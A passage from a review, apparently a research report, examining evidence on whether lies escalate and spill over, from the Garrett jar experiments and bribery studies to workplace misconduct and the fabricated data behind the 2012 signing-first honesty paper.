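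A gap of 40 percentage points is an effect size of about 0.9, far above the pooled average of almost zero. The first act was also barely a misdeed, since the women wore what the experimenter handed them and gained nothing by it. If such slight dishonesty more than doubled the rate of cheating, we would expect experiments with real misdeeds to show strong negative consistency, but on average they don't. Two of the three authors also co-wrote a 2012 paper that contained fabricated data. The sunglasses study is not one of Gino's four papers with manipulated data, but a result this surprising needs independent confirmation before we give it much weight.

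In Ploner and Regner (2013), a die roll decided how much money each participant had in a later game, in which they could share it with someone else. Some participants reported the roll themselves and could lie about it, while others rolled in front of the experimenter. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one varied whether people could cheat for money. Ferguson and colleagues list it among those that found no effect on later generosity. But the later game measured sharing, so the result doesn't show whether the people who cheated would have lied again.

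Gneezy, Imas and Madarász (2014) found that people who had lied for money were more likely to give to charity afterwards than people who had told the truth. Participants chose whether to lie, so the two groups may have differed in generosity from the start. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, since we would expect people who lie for money to be less generous by nature. Liars may also give more because they have more money, so a fair comparison needs honest people with the same earnings.

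Participants who knew in advance that they would be able to donate behaved less ethically than those who did not. A chance to make amends may therefore encourage the dishonesty it is supposed to make up for. For example, a company's charity day might ease the conscience of an employee who inflates her sales figures. If so, making amends after cheating would not be evidence that a person had stopped cheating.

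Gneezy and colleagues attribute the extra giving to a temporary rise in guilt. If they are right, experiments that measure the second act within minutes test people when they feel most inclined to make amends. The lesson that cheating pays could last much longer than the guilt. Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments with both acts in a single session, because other good and bad deeds in between could have confused the results. That was reasonable, but it means none of their 132 effects could show a decline in honesty that begins after the guilt has worn off.

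## 2009 onwards: do lies grow when they are repeated?

The experiments on bad deeds usually give people one further chance to misbehave, so they can't show whether dishonesty keeps growing when the same temptation returns many times. People who commit large frauds often say that theirs grew this way. Bernard Madoff, who ran a vast investment fraud, reportedly told his secretary that a person starts by taking a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, gets comfortable, and soon it has snowballed. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) opens with this story. The story may be true, or Madoff may have preferred to remember a deliberate decision to steal as a gradual slide.

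### Sixty jars of pennies

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of escalation. Each participant advised a partner, who was really an actor, on how much money a glass jar held. The participant saw a large photograph of the jar, which contained between £15 and £35 in pennies. The partner supposedly saw a smaller picture for one second and then submitted an estimate for both of them.

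The partner supposedly believed that both players would earn the most if the estimates were accurate. Before each block of 60 trials, the experimenters privately told the participant the real rule.

| Block | Participant gains if the estimate is | Partner gains if the estimate is | Average dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Accurate | Accurate | – |
| Lying helps the liar and hurts the partner | Too high | Accurate | £7.11 |
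| Lying helps both | Too high | Too high | £12.84 |
| Lying hurts the liar and helps the partner | Accurate | Too high | −£0.16 |

Garrett and colleagues calculated dishonesty by subtracting a person's baseline advice for a jar from her advice for the same jar in another block. If she said £22 on average in the baseline and £30 when exaggeration paid, her dishonesty on that trial was £8. Growing lies were unlikely to reflect boredom with the rewards, because participants never learned how much they had earned on a trial and expected payment for only one trial, chosen at random.

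The researchers measured escalation by fitting a line to each person's dishonesty over the 60 trials. On average, dishonesty rose when lying helped the liar, whether it hurt the partner (p = 0.001) or helped the partner too (p = 0.03). It did not rise when lying cost the liar money.

Engelmann and Fehr call the increase "small but gradual". If the slopes were normally distributed, the reported statistics imply that lies grew for about two-thirds of people when lying hurt the partner. The researchers also averaged dishonesty across all 55 people on each trial, and these averages correlated with trial number at 0.66 when lying hurt the partner and 0.83 when it helped both. Averaging cancels out most of the random variation, so these correlations greatly overstate how closely each person's lies tracked trial number. A correlation of 0.12 within each person would produce one of about 0.67 in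 the averages, even though trial number would explain less than 2% of the variation in any one person's lies.

People hardly lied when lying cost them money, so the lack of growth in that block means little. Garrett and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which a lie helped one player and left the other unaffected. People did lie for their partner's benefit in this experiment, but only lies for their own benefit grew significantly, and the difference in growth was significant (p = 0.01). Self-serving lies also grew when the liar had to understate the amount, so people were not simply drifting towards higher numbers.

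SBS's *Brain adapts to dishonesty* gives the sample size as 58 people, while Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* gives 80. According to the paper, the first experiment recruited 58 people and analysed data from 55, and the second tested 35 and analysed data from 25, for a total of 80 people analysed. One of the four authors, Dan Ariely, also co-wrote the 2012 paper with fabricated data, but Garrett collected the data for this study and analysed them with Tali Sharot.

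At the end of the second experiment, the researchers told people that the partner was an actor, and 10 of the 35 said they had suspected it. The researchers excluded all ten. In the first experiment, they asked less directly and excluded only one person for suspicion. If the same share had seen through the deception there, about 16 of the 55 would have known that they were not misleading anyone.

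### What the amygdala signal shows

In the first experiment, 28 people did the task in an fMRI scanner, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. The researchers analysed data from 25 of them, focusing on areas linked to emotion in a database of 11,406 earlier studies. These areas were mostly in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain.

They first found that a self-serving lie of a given size went with a stronger signal early in the block than later on (p = 0.027). They then tested whether a fall in the signal predicted a bigger lie on the next trial:

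1. They divided the signal on each trial by the pounds of dishonesty on that trial.
2. They subtracted this figure from the one for the previous trial, to see how far the response per pound had fallen.
3. They tested whether larger falls came before larger increases in dishonesty.

Suppose someone's signal is 6 units for a £3 lie and 6 units again for a £4 lie on the next trial. The response per pound has fallen from 2 units to 1.5, so the person's third lie should be bigger than £4. This pattern held on average for self-serving lies (p = 0.021), but not when lying cost the liar money. The effect size is about 0.5 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.9). Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist outside the team, told Scientific American that the result needed replication in a larger sample.

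The calculation also has a weakness, because the size of the current lie enters both the predictor and the outcome. Suppose a person's signal stays at −1 on every trual, while her lies go from £8 to £2 and back to £8. Her signal per pound goes from −0.125 to −0.5, which counts as a fall of 0.375, and her next lie grows by £6. The fall seems to predict the bigger lie, even though her brain response never changed. With a constant signal of +1, a rise would seem to predict the bigger lie instead.

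Garrett and colleagues found no positive average response in this region, so negative signals are a realistic possibility. They checked their result by pairing each person's brain data with someone else's behaviour 1,000 times, and over 95% of these mismatched analyses found nothing. But if they calculated the signal per pound before mismatching people, the check would have removed the arithmetical link as well as any real effect, so they could not use it to distinguish the two.

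Even a secure link between amygdala activity and growing lies would not show that the liars felt less uncomfortable, because the amygdala also responds to things that are pleasant, new or important. How safely we can infer emotion from its activity depends on how often it is active without emotion and how likely emotion was beforehand. Suppose emotional tasks activate it 60% of the time and other tasks 20%. Seeing activity would then raise a 50% chance of emotion to 75%, but a 20% chance to only 43%.

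Garrett and colleagues call their emotional interpretation speculative. They consider pleasure a less likely explanation because the nucleus accumbens, a region more closely tied to reward, did not show the same decline. A later review, *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, suggests that the amygdala may represent moral standards, which weaken as people lie. Engelmann and Fehr recommend measuring bodily arousal during the task and asking people how they feel. They also suggest that lying may become a habit.

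### Discomfort, learning or practice

Lies could grow for at least three reasons, each with different implications for spillover. One is that people become less uncomfortable with lying in general. If so, someone who has told sixty lies about jars should find it easier to lie about her expenses, and her arousal should fall as her lies grow. Lies that help only a partner may not escalate, because they cause little discomfort to begin with.

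Alternatively, people may learn that nothing happens to liars. The experimenters gave no feedback, but each trial that passes without a complaint is some evidence that nobody is checking. If so, people who know from the outset that they can't be caught should start with large lies and have little reason to increase them. Watching someone else lie safely should have the same effect as lying oneself, and spillover would be likely only where people expect equally little checking. People who lie for their own gain probably have more to fear from exposure than people who lie to help a partner, so learning, like fading discomfort, would make self-serving lies grow more. The jar experiments therefore can't separate the two explanations.

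The second experiment does count against practice as an explanation. Adding £5 to an honest estimate is the same mental operation whoever benefits, so practice should have made both kinds of lie grow.

Practice does make lying easier, though. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele and colleagues (2012) had 42 people answer simple questions truthfully or falsely on instruction. People usually take longer and make more errors when they lie. During training, one group lied on 75% of trials, another on 50% and a third on 25%. Lying became easier for the group that lied most and harder for the group that mostly told the truth. In a later test where everyone lied half the time, these changes persisted only for the questions people had practised. If this result holds for voluntary lies, a student who has often lied about her essays should find that lie easier to tell, but not a lie about her taxes.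 However, participants lied only when told to and earned nothing by it, so the study did not test whether practice makes people more willing to lie.

Some people may also have planned to increase their lies. In the second jar experiment, participants could tick as many strategies as they liked, and 44% ticked gradually increasing their self-serving lies. But 28% ticked the same option for lies that helped their partner, and those lies did not grow significantly, so the answers are a poor guide to what people did.

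### Does the growth replicate?

The second jar experiment partly replicated the first, but no other team seems to have published a direct replication. The closest test is *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022). In three preregistered experiments, 40, 46 and 66 people reported dozens of private die rolls while remembering strings of letters. They expected to earn more by reporting higher numbers, except in part of the third experiment, where they expected to lose less by reporting lower ones. Dishonesty did not change significantly over time in any experiment.

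In the first experiment, the average report was 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, where honest reports would average 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 0.24 to almost zero, so dishonesty is unlikely to have risen noticeably. Reis and colleagues suspected that people had grown used to the rewards because every trial counted towards their pay, so in the second experiment they compared this rule with one like Garrett and colleagues', in which only one randomly chosen trial counted. Lying did not escalate under either rule.

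The memory task makes these results harder to compare with the jar experiments. In the first two experiments, people lied less when they had more letters to remember, so fatigue from the memory task could have hidden some escalation. People also couldn't report a die roll above six, whereas they could exaggerate the contents of a jar a little more each time. Some analyses of change over time were exploratory. Still, Abeler and colleagues' much larger collection of experiments also showed no clear trend when people reported private outcomes repeatedly. Escalation in the jar task may be real, but lies do not seem to grow automatically when people repeat them.

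### Small steps and sudden opportunities

In the jar experiments the temptation stayed the same throughout a block. Other researchers have varied how quickly it grows. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four studies in which people had several chances to cheat. In one, participants did a matrix task over three rounds while the payment per solved grid rose.

An increase in cheating over those rounds would not by itself show escalation, because the reward also increased, so Welsh and colleagues needed a comparison group that faced the highest payment abruptly. People cheated more when the temptation had grown gradually. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, in which people excuse each act to themselves. Prompting people to focus on avoiding mistakes weakened the effect. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) also lists gradual change among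 the conditions that may encourage moral disengagement.

Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015) found that the odds of cheating were almost three times higher at the end of a series than earlier, apparently because people did not want to regret missing their last chance. This effect could explain a late jump in a three-round task, although both groups in Welsh and colleagues' design reached the same final round. It is a less likely explanation for steady growth over 60 jars, because it may be limited to series of fewer than about 20 opportunities.

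Taguchi, Miwa and Yamamoto, in *The Effect of Escalating Lies on Business Ethics*, studied a different kind of gradual change in a repeated sender–receiver game. Lying harmed nobody at first, but the payoffs changed step by step until it harmed the other player, and people went on lying.

Gradual change can also affect the people who check for cheating. Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked participants to approve or reject someone else's estimates of the money in jars. Participants approved inflated estimates more readily when the inflation had grown gradually over many rounds than when it appeared all at once. A cheat could therefore get away with larger lies over time because her supervisor becomes less strict, even if her own attitude to lying stays the same. The paper is not one of Gino's four with manipulated data, but independent evidence would be more persuasive.

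Bribery experiments suggest the opposite. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues reported four experiments in which severe corruption was more common when people could engage in it immediately than when it followed smaller corrupt acts. The researchers kept the payoffs the same, so larger rewards for sudden bribery can't explain the difference. Participants' judgements of how bad the acts were couldn't explain it either. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes the first experiment as a five-round auction game.

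In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggests that people may be reluctant to act corruptly several times in quick succession. A gradual route to a large bribe also gives them more than one chance to stop. Suppose 60% of people would pay a large bribe if the chance came suddenly, while on the gradual route 70% would pay a small bribe and 75% of those would go on to pay a large one. Then only about 53% would pay the large bribe on the gradual route. Someone who watched only those who had paid the small bribe would see most of them continue, and might conclude that small bribes lead to large ones.

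The bribery results contradict Welsh and colleagues' less directly than they seem to. A person can claim one more grid than she solved without feeling she has done much wrong, whereas even a small bribe is clearly corrupt. Small steps may therefore encourage cheating mainly when each one is easy to excuse. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying how obvious the wrongdoing is while keeping the steps and payoffs the same.

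### Looking back from exposed frauds

Companies publish results regularly and can misreport each time, so corporate accounting should be a good place to look for escalation. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting*, examined 49 firms that had faced SEC enforcement action. In about a quarter of cases, the misstatement met the legal standard for intent. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism and was not necessarily deliberate, but it left executives more likely to misreport on purpose later. Larger samples of firms also supported a role for executive overconfidence.

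Accounting can force this kind of growth. Suppose a company makes sales of £100 million every quarter but reports £110 million by counting £10 million of next quarter's sales early, because its chief executive expects demand to rise. If demand stays flat, only £90 million is left for the next quarter, and the company must bring forward £20 million to report £110 million again. The quarter after that, it needs £30 million. The false part of the accounts has tripled, even if the executive has become no more comfortable with lying. The executive could have avoided the later lies by confessing after the first quarter, so the growth may reflect fear of exposure more than a gradual loss of honesty.

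Scientific American describes a similar progression at Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, a technology company whose co-chief executive first allowed it to book sales that had not quite closed. Later, people at the company forged customers' signatures and reported millions of dollars in fake sales. But companies like this are discovered partly because their frauds become large. A firm that exaggerates slightly once and then stops may go undetected, as Dyck and colleagues estimate most corporate frauds do.

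Suppose 1,000 firms begin with a small misstatement, and 100 of them escalate. If regulators catch half of the firms that escalate and only 5% of the others, they expose 50 growing frauds and 45 small ones. More than half of the exposed frauds grew, although only 10% of all the frauds did. To find the true rate, researchers would need to audit a random sample of firms and then follow all the misreporting ones, including those that stopped. They also could not rely on the fraudsters' own accounts, because people who planned a large fraud would look more sympathetic if they said it started small.

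### Growth within one task

Garrett and colleagues speculate that a weaker amygdala response could also lead to more risk-taking or violence, but their participants only gave advice about jars. Almost no research on growing lies has measured honesty in a different task afterwards. The laboratory studies also provide little evidence about whether lies grow over months or years, and WIRED UK's *Our brains desensitise to lies* (2016) noted this limitation in the hour-long jar experiment.

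Researchers could use the jar design for a first test of spillover. The order of the blocks varied between participants, so they could check whether people who had just completed a self-serving block told larger lies at the start of the next one. For a proper test, they would randomly assign people to a self-serving or an honest block and measure their honesty in another setting some days later. To detect an effect of 0.24, they would need nearly ten times as many people as the first jar experiment had.

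## 2008 onwards: workplaces and institutions that pay for dishonesty

A job can reward the same dishonest act every working day for years. An inspector who passes cars that should fail keeps her customers, and a salesman who hides a fault earns his commission. If rewarded cheating makes people less honest in general, we should see that in jobs like these. So far, the research supports only the narrower claim that people quickly learn what a setting allows, and that some of what they learn carries over to the next situation for at least a few minutes. Researchers have hardly tested whether such settings make people less honest elsewhere for longer than that.

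### Paying for lies, then cutting the pay

In *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, Belot and Van de Ven (2019) paid people well for lying and then cut the pay to see whether they would keep lying. In their first experiment, 138 students in Amsterdam played buyers and sellers. In each round, the seller privately drew a green card (a good product) or a red card (a bad one) and reported a colour to the buyer. After a short conversation, the buyer guessed the card's colour and earned €20 for a correct guess.

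When the reward for lying was high, the seller earned €30 if the buyer guessed green and nothing if the buyer guessed red. When it was low, the seller earned €18 for a green guess and €12 for a red one. One group of sellers had the high reward in the first half of the session and the low reward in the second, and the other group had the reverse order. The table shows how often sellers with a red card claimed it was green.

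| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, then low | 87% | 27% |
| Low reward, then high | 48% | 54% |

Sellers lied much less when the reward fell. After several rounds of lying for a high reward, they lied less for the low one than sellers who began with it (27% against 48%). But they faced the low reward later in the session, when lying might have declined anyway. A second experiment, with 188 people who chatted by computer, added a group with the low reward throughout. That group's lying rate also fell, to 49% in the second half, compared with 37% for sellers who had started with the high reward. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30 points lower to 6 points higher for those who started with the high reward, so the earlier reward is unlikely to have increased later lying by much.

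Belot and Van de Ven describe persistence with a simple model:

Second-half lying rate = *a* + (1 − *λ*)*b* × current reward + *λb* × earlier reward + *t*

Each reward is 1 if high and 0 if low. The rate at the start under a low reward is *a*, the high reward adds *b*, and *t* is any change over time that would happen regardless. If *λ* is 0, only the current reward matters, and if it is 1, only the earlier one does. In the first experiment, *a* is 48 and *b* is 87 − 48 = 39, which gives two equations for the second half:

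- High reward, then low: 27 = 48 + 39*λ* + *t*
- Low reward, then high: 54 = 87 − 39*λ* + *t*

The solution is *t* = −27 and *λ* = 0.15. So if lying declined equally in both groups, about 15% of the first reward's effect, or 6 percentage points, persisted. With only about 34 sellers in each group, the true figure could easily be zero.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain the drop in lying, because it came suddenly when the reward changed, and sellers wrote messages of about the same length in both halves. Guilt is harder to rule out. Belot and Van de Ven argue that a wish to make amends doesn't fit such a sudden drop either, but people might act on their guilt only once honesty costs them little.

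The task stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests whether lying continues after the reward for it shrinks, not whether it spills over to other tasks. Sessions lasted only about an hour and a half, and Belot and Van de Ven note that habits take time to form. A salesman who has hidden faults for ten years might find it harder to stop.

### Games in which selfishness pays

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand randomly assigned people to settings that rewarded different conduct, then measured how they behaved in new games. In the first stage, pairs of people repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. They earned 4 units each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 units in one version of the game and 6 in the other, and the cooperator earned nothing.

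The versions also differed in how long people stayed with the same partner. After each round, the pair played again with a probability of 7/8 in the cooperative version and 1/8 in the selfish one. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, and never again afterwards. In the cooperative version, defecting gains you 5 − 4 = 1 unit now but loses you 3 units in each later round, or 21 units over the average of seven more rounds. In the selfish version, you gain 2 units and lose only about 0.4, because the average is a seventh of a round more. People soon learned to cooperate in the first version and defect in the second.

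After less than 20 minutes in either a cooperative or a selfish version of the first stage, 96 people in a Harvard laboratory played one-off games with strangers. In one of these, the dictator game, a person receives 100 units (about $3.30) and decides how much to give to somebody who has no say. People from the cooperative version gave 22.7% on average, and people from the selfish version gave 9.5%. In an online replication with 237 Americans, the averages were 27.4% and 16.5%. The online recipients had not played the first stage, so givers had less reason to treat them like their earlier partners.

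Differences in wealth don't explain the result, because the researchers gave the selfish group more money at the start. But they assigned each session as a whole to one version, and there were only six sessions. If one session went badly, it would have affected everyone in it, so the laboratory evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The online result reduces this concern.

This is good evidence that people can carry a rewarded way of behaving into a situation that doesn't reward it. It isn't evidence about honesty, because people who defect or keep their money in these games don't lie or break any rules. The experiments also had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much the selfish version reduced generosity and how much the cooperative version increased it. Peysakhovich and Rand expect Americans to behave like the cooperative group by default, which would mean that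 most of the difference came from the selfish version reducing generosity. In a later experiment with a control group, people who had played under a central system of punishment were more generous afterwards than people who had played without one, which suggests that good rules can also raise generosity.

The researchers measured generosity immediately after the first stage, and other experiments give mixed evidence on how long such effects last. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two experiments in which the rules stopped rewarding cooperation partway through. People were more cooperative at the start of the second part than at the end, but the effect faded quickly. They also cite an experiment by Herz and Taubinsky (2013) in which competitive markets caused a large and persistent drop in people's concern for fairness.

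The effect on giving was clearest among people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong. The 31 people who answered all three correctly showed no significant effect, but that group is too small to show that careful thinkers are unaffected. The pattern fits the researchers' theory that people carry over a habit when they don't stop to think about whether it suits the new situation. If the theory is right, asking employees to pause before they sign an expense claim might undo some of the effect.

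### Ticket inspections in Lyon

Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021), in *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, measured honesty directly, outside the laboratory. Research assistants on trams and buses in Lyon noted whether passengers validated a ticket. When one of these passengers got off, an actor followed, pretended to pick up a €5 note just behind them, and asked whether they had dropped it. The passenger could gain €5 by lying. Inspectors had checked tickets on only some of the journeys.

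| Passengers | Took the note after no inspection | Took the note after an inspection | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare dodgers | 53% of 140 | 67% of 100 | 14 points (2 to 26) |
| Ticket holders | 32% of 140 | 51% of 104 | 19 points (7 to 31) |

Inspections seem to have made both groups less honest a few minutes later. But the transport company decided where and when to inspect, so this was not a randomised experiment. Inspections were more common in the city centre, on certain lines and in the early afternoon. Adjusting for place, time, line and the passengers' apparent age and wealth made little difference to the results, but the journeys could still have differed in less visible ways.

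The reason for the effect is also unclear. Fare dodgers might have wanted to recover the cost of their fine, but that can't explain the effect on ticket holders, who weren't fined. Ticket holders took the note more often after meeting a large team of inspectors than a small one, so Galeotti and colleagues suggest that a large team makes people think cheating is common. In their survey, ticket holders who had just been inspected guessed that 29% of passengers dodge fares, and the others guessed 31%, which doesn't support this explanation. But the survey included only about 50 inspected passengers and couldn't test the effect of team size.

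The experiment tested the effect of inspections, but it also allows a rough comparison between rewarded and punished cheating. Among fare dodgers who met no inspector, and so got away with it, 53% took the note, compared with 67% of those who met inspectors, who normally fined them. So in the short run, getting away with a free ride did not leave people less honest than getting caught. Inspections affected ticket holders at least as much, so getting caught seems to have added nothing to the effect of the inspection itself. Neither comparison shows how dodging a fare affects a person's honesty, because the passengers chose whether to pay.

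### Vehicle inspectors who changed garages

Few experiments on honesty last longer than an afternoon, so evidence on longer exposure to rewarded cheating has to come from real jobs. Several American states require vehicle emissions tests and let private garages do them. An inspector can pass a car that would otherwise fail by temporarily adjusting its engine, or even by testing a cleaner car in its place. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* examines 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and shows that garages have a financial reason to be lenient. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

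*Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) used more than three million vehicle emissions tests from 2003 and 2004 to study inspectors who worked at more than one garage. An inspector's pass rate should change from one garage to another if garages influence their staff, but stay the same if lenient garages simply hire lenient people.

The researchers first estimated how lenient each garage was using only tests by an inspector's colleagues, so that her own leniency wasn't part of the measure used to explain it. They adjusted for each car's mileage, make, model and age, and for the month and area. Then they compared the same inspector's leniency at different garages, which removes the effect of any lasting trait she has.

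Pierce and Snyder found that inspectors who changed garages moved towards their new colleagues' pass rate but kept some of their own tendency. For example, an inspector who passed 88% of cars at a garage where her colleagues did the same, then moved to one where comparable cars passed 94% of the time, would probably end up with a rate between the two. The garage's influence was strongest at large facilities and chains, and weakest for inspectors who carried out the most tests.

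Inspectors adjusted almost immediately when they moved to a new garage, with little sign of a gradual shift. If working at a lenient garage had eroded their character, we would expect them to become more lenient over months and to carry some of that leniency to a stricter employer. It is more likely that they learned what the new garage expected and did it. Some inspectors also worked at several garages during the same period. If an inspector was lenient at one and strict at another in the same week, local rules and incentives explain the difference much better than a change in character does.

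A high pass rate suggests fraud but doesn't prove it. If a garage's customers look after their cars unusually well, all its inspectors, including newcomers, will pass more of them, and mileage and model don't fully capture how well a car is maintained. Inspectors also chose their moves, so someone who was already becoming less strict might have looked for a garage that suited her. That explanation would be hard to reconcile with very fast adjustment, unless her standards happened to change just as she moved.

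Pierce and Snyder use "spillovers" to mean an employer's influence on its employees' conduct at work. This isn't spillover in the sense of this report, because inspectors do the same kind of test before and after they change garages. Nobody measured whether inspectors at lenient garages were also more likely to cheat on their taxes.

### Financial advisers who gained new colleagues

People usually choose their employers, which makes influence at work hard to separate from selection. In *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018), Dimmock, Gerken and Graham avoided this problem by studying mergers between American financial advisory firms. A merger can put an adviser in the same office as people she didn't choose to work with, some of whom have a record of misconduct, such as customer complaints that led to a large settlement.

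The researchers compared different branches of the same merging firm, because badly run firms may be more likely to merge, and a merger may itself disrupt supervision or put pressure on sales. All branches share those problems, but only some gain colleagues with a history of misconduct. Advisers who met such colleagues were about 37% more likely to commit misconduct themselves. If 1% of advisers would otherwise have done so, the share would rise to about 1.4%. The researchers estimated that each case of misconduct leads on average to another 0.59 cases through its influence on colleagues.

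This design deals with selection better than the vehicle inspector study does, because advisers have little say in which branch theirs merges with. But branches with dishonest staff may also have had lax managers, and advisers might respond to the manager rather than to their colleagues. The effect was stronger between colleagues of similar background, which is easier to explain if people learn directly from one another.

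An adviser might learn from a colleague how to sell an unsuitable product without attracting attention, or might see from the colleague's career that misconduct goes unpunished. Both lessons apply mainly to selling financial products. If the adviser instead came to think that honesty is for fools, she might behave worse at home too. Misconduct records can't distinguish these possibilities, so a useful next step would be to give advisers a die-roll task before a merger and again a year later.

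### Countries where rule-breaking is common

A person's own country is the environment that lasts longest. Gächter and Schulz (2016) compared young people in 23 countries, using an index of how common corruption, tax evasion and political fraud were in each.

Participants rolled a die twice in private and had to report the first roll. Reporting a 1 to 5 earned that many units, and reporting a 6 earned nothing, so honest reports would average 2.5 units. The second roll was meant to give participants an easy excuse for misreporting, since someone who rolled a 2 and then a 5 had at least seen a 5. Anyone who always reported the higher-paying roll would average about 3.5 units.

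People claimed more in countries where rule-breaking was more common. Gächter and Schulz used index values from 2003, when most of the participants were children, so the participants' own conduct can't have caused the national figures. But poverty, schooling or family culture could have affected both the national figures and what participants claimed. Even if corrupt institutions make citizens less honest, they could do so by example rather than by rewarding the citizens' own cheating.

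In the chocolate experiments described earlier, by contrast, lying did not correlate with international indices of how honest each country's institutions are. But the estimates for individual countries were rough. With 90 people in a country and 18% of losers lying, the 95% interval for that share is about 20 points either way, which could easily hide a modest link. The task may also matter, since it gave people no second toss to use as an excuse.

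### Bankers reminded of their job

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tried to measure the effect of an industry's norms on 128 employees of a large international bank. Some first answered questions about their work, and others about everyday matters such as how much television they watched. They all then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with up to $200 at stake.

The bankers who had thought about their job reported wins on 58.2% of tosses, and the others reported wins on 51.6%. The earlier formula for coin tosses implies that the first group misreported about 16% of their losing tosses and the second group about 3%. The researchers saw no similar effect when they reminded people in other industries of their jobs. They concluded that the business culture of banking weakens honesty.

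The experiment randomized only the reminder, so it can't show what a career in banking does to a person. It also provides some evidence against a general loss of honesty. The bankers in the second group worked in the same industry, yet reported almost exactly what honest people would. If banking had made them dishonest in general, they should have cheated even without the reminder.

The effect may not apply to bankers elsewhere. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with more bankers, in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found no significant increase in dishonesty after the reminder. They suggested that banking cultures differ between places. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks choose whether to take part and those that agree may be unusual, which could have undermined the replication.

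This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the original experiment, which relied on a single bank. That experiment was also small enough for chance to matter. If reports varied slightly more between people than honest tosses would, the 95% interval for the 6.6-point gap runs from about zero to 13. The original result might be true of that bank or might be partly luck, but in either case it is poor support for the claim that banking makes people dishonest.

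### Students whose classmates cheat

Research on students measures peer influence more directly, though usually with questionnaires. A meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues (2022) found a moderately strong link between how much students think their peers cheat and how much cheating they admit to.

A correlation between students' own cheating and how much they think their peers cheat doesn't show that cheating spreads from one student to another, because several other things would also produce it. Students choose their friends, classmates share the same exams and the same lax or strict teachers, and people who cheat tend to assume that others do too. Suppose half the students in a class cheat, and each student guesses the overall rate from her own conduct and that of a few friends she chose because they are like her. The cheats will guess high and the others low, even if nobody has influenced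 anyone.

Experiments can avoid this by controlling who learns about other people's cheating. In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021), 560 participants each saw a number from one to six and could misreport it for money. Telling some of them how dishonest others had been had at most a weak effect on average. This is much weaker than the correlation among students, but information about strangers is also a much weaker influence than a friend who cheats beside you every term.

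In laboratory experiments, Goerg, Himmler and König (*Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, 2024) found that people who watched someone break a norm in one situation went on to break other norms in different situations. The effect was greater when people saw the two norms as similar. This fits Burton's finding that schoolchildren's honesty was more consistent across similar tests.

Seeing someone break a norm could affect observers' behaviour even in fairly dissimilar situations, but only if the observers had earlier had a chance to break the same norm. For example, a student who has had the chance to copy might become less careful about money after seeing a classmate copy, while one who has never had that chance might not. The experiments tested the effect of seeing someone else cheat, so they don't show that a person who cheats alone and profits, without seeing anyone else cheat,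 becomes less honest in other settings.

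## 2012 to 2026: fabricated data, failed replications and what remains

Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely each co-wrote several of the studies described so far, including the counterfeit sunglasses experiment. They also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that the journal retracted in 2021, after other researchers found strong evidence of fabricated data in one of its studies. Harvard has since dismissed Gino over altered data in four papers, though she denies being responsible for the alterations, and a second journal has retracted another of Ariely's papers. The reliability of the evidence on escalation and spillover now depends on who handled the data in each study and whether independent researchers have found the same result.

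### Signing at the top

In the 2012 paper, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman claimed that people are more honest if they sign a promise of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. In the first of its three studies, 101 people scored their own maths puzzles for money and then claimed expenses on a form. The paper reported that 79% of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In the third study, a car insurer asked 13,488 customers for their current odometer readings. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles since their last reading than those who signed at the bottom, which looked like greater honesty because high mileage can raise a premium.

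In 2020, Kristal, Whillans and all five original authors published six new studies, none of which found that signing first reduces dishonesty. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles at the earlier reading, long before anyone signed. Random assignment should prevent a gap that large. If readings had a standard deviation of 50,000 miles, chance would produce a gap of more than 1,700 miles between groups of this size only 5% of the time. They suggested that the random assignment had failed, and they posted the data online.

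A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and worked with the authors of the blog Data Colada, who published four signs of fabrication in August 2021. The easiest to follow concerns how far people had driven between the two readings. Normally, many people drive a moderate distance and few drive very little or a great deal. But suppose someone had invented the distances with a random number generator set between 0 and 50,000 miles. Every band of 500 miles would then contain about 1% of the 13,488 customers, or 135 people. These are the numbers in the file for customers' first cars:

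| Miles driven between readings | Customers in the file | Expected from random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 115 | 135 |
| 5,000 to 5,500 | 136 | 135 |
| 10,000 to 10,500 | 134 | 135 |
| 49,500 to 50,000 | 126 | 135 |
| Over 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

About as many people had apparently driven almost 50,000 miles as had hardly driven at all, and nobody had driven more than 50,000, which is not how real drivers' mileage is distributed.

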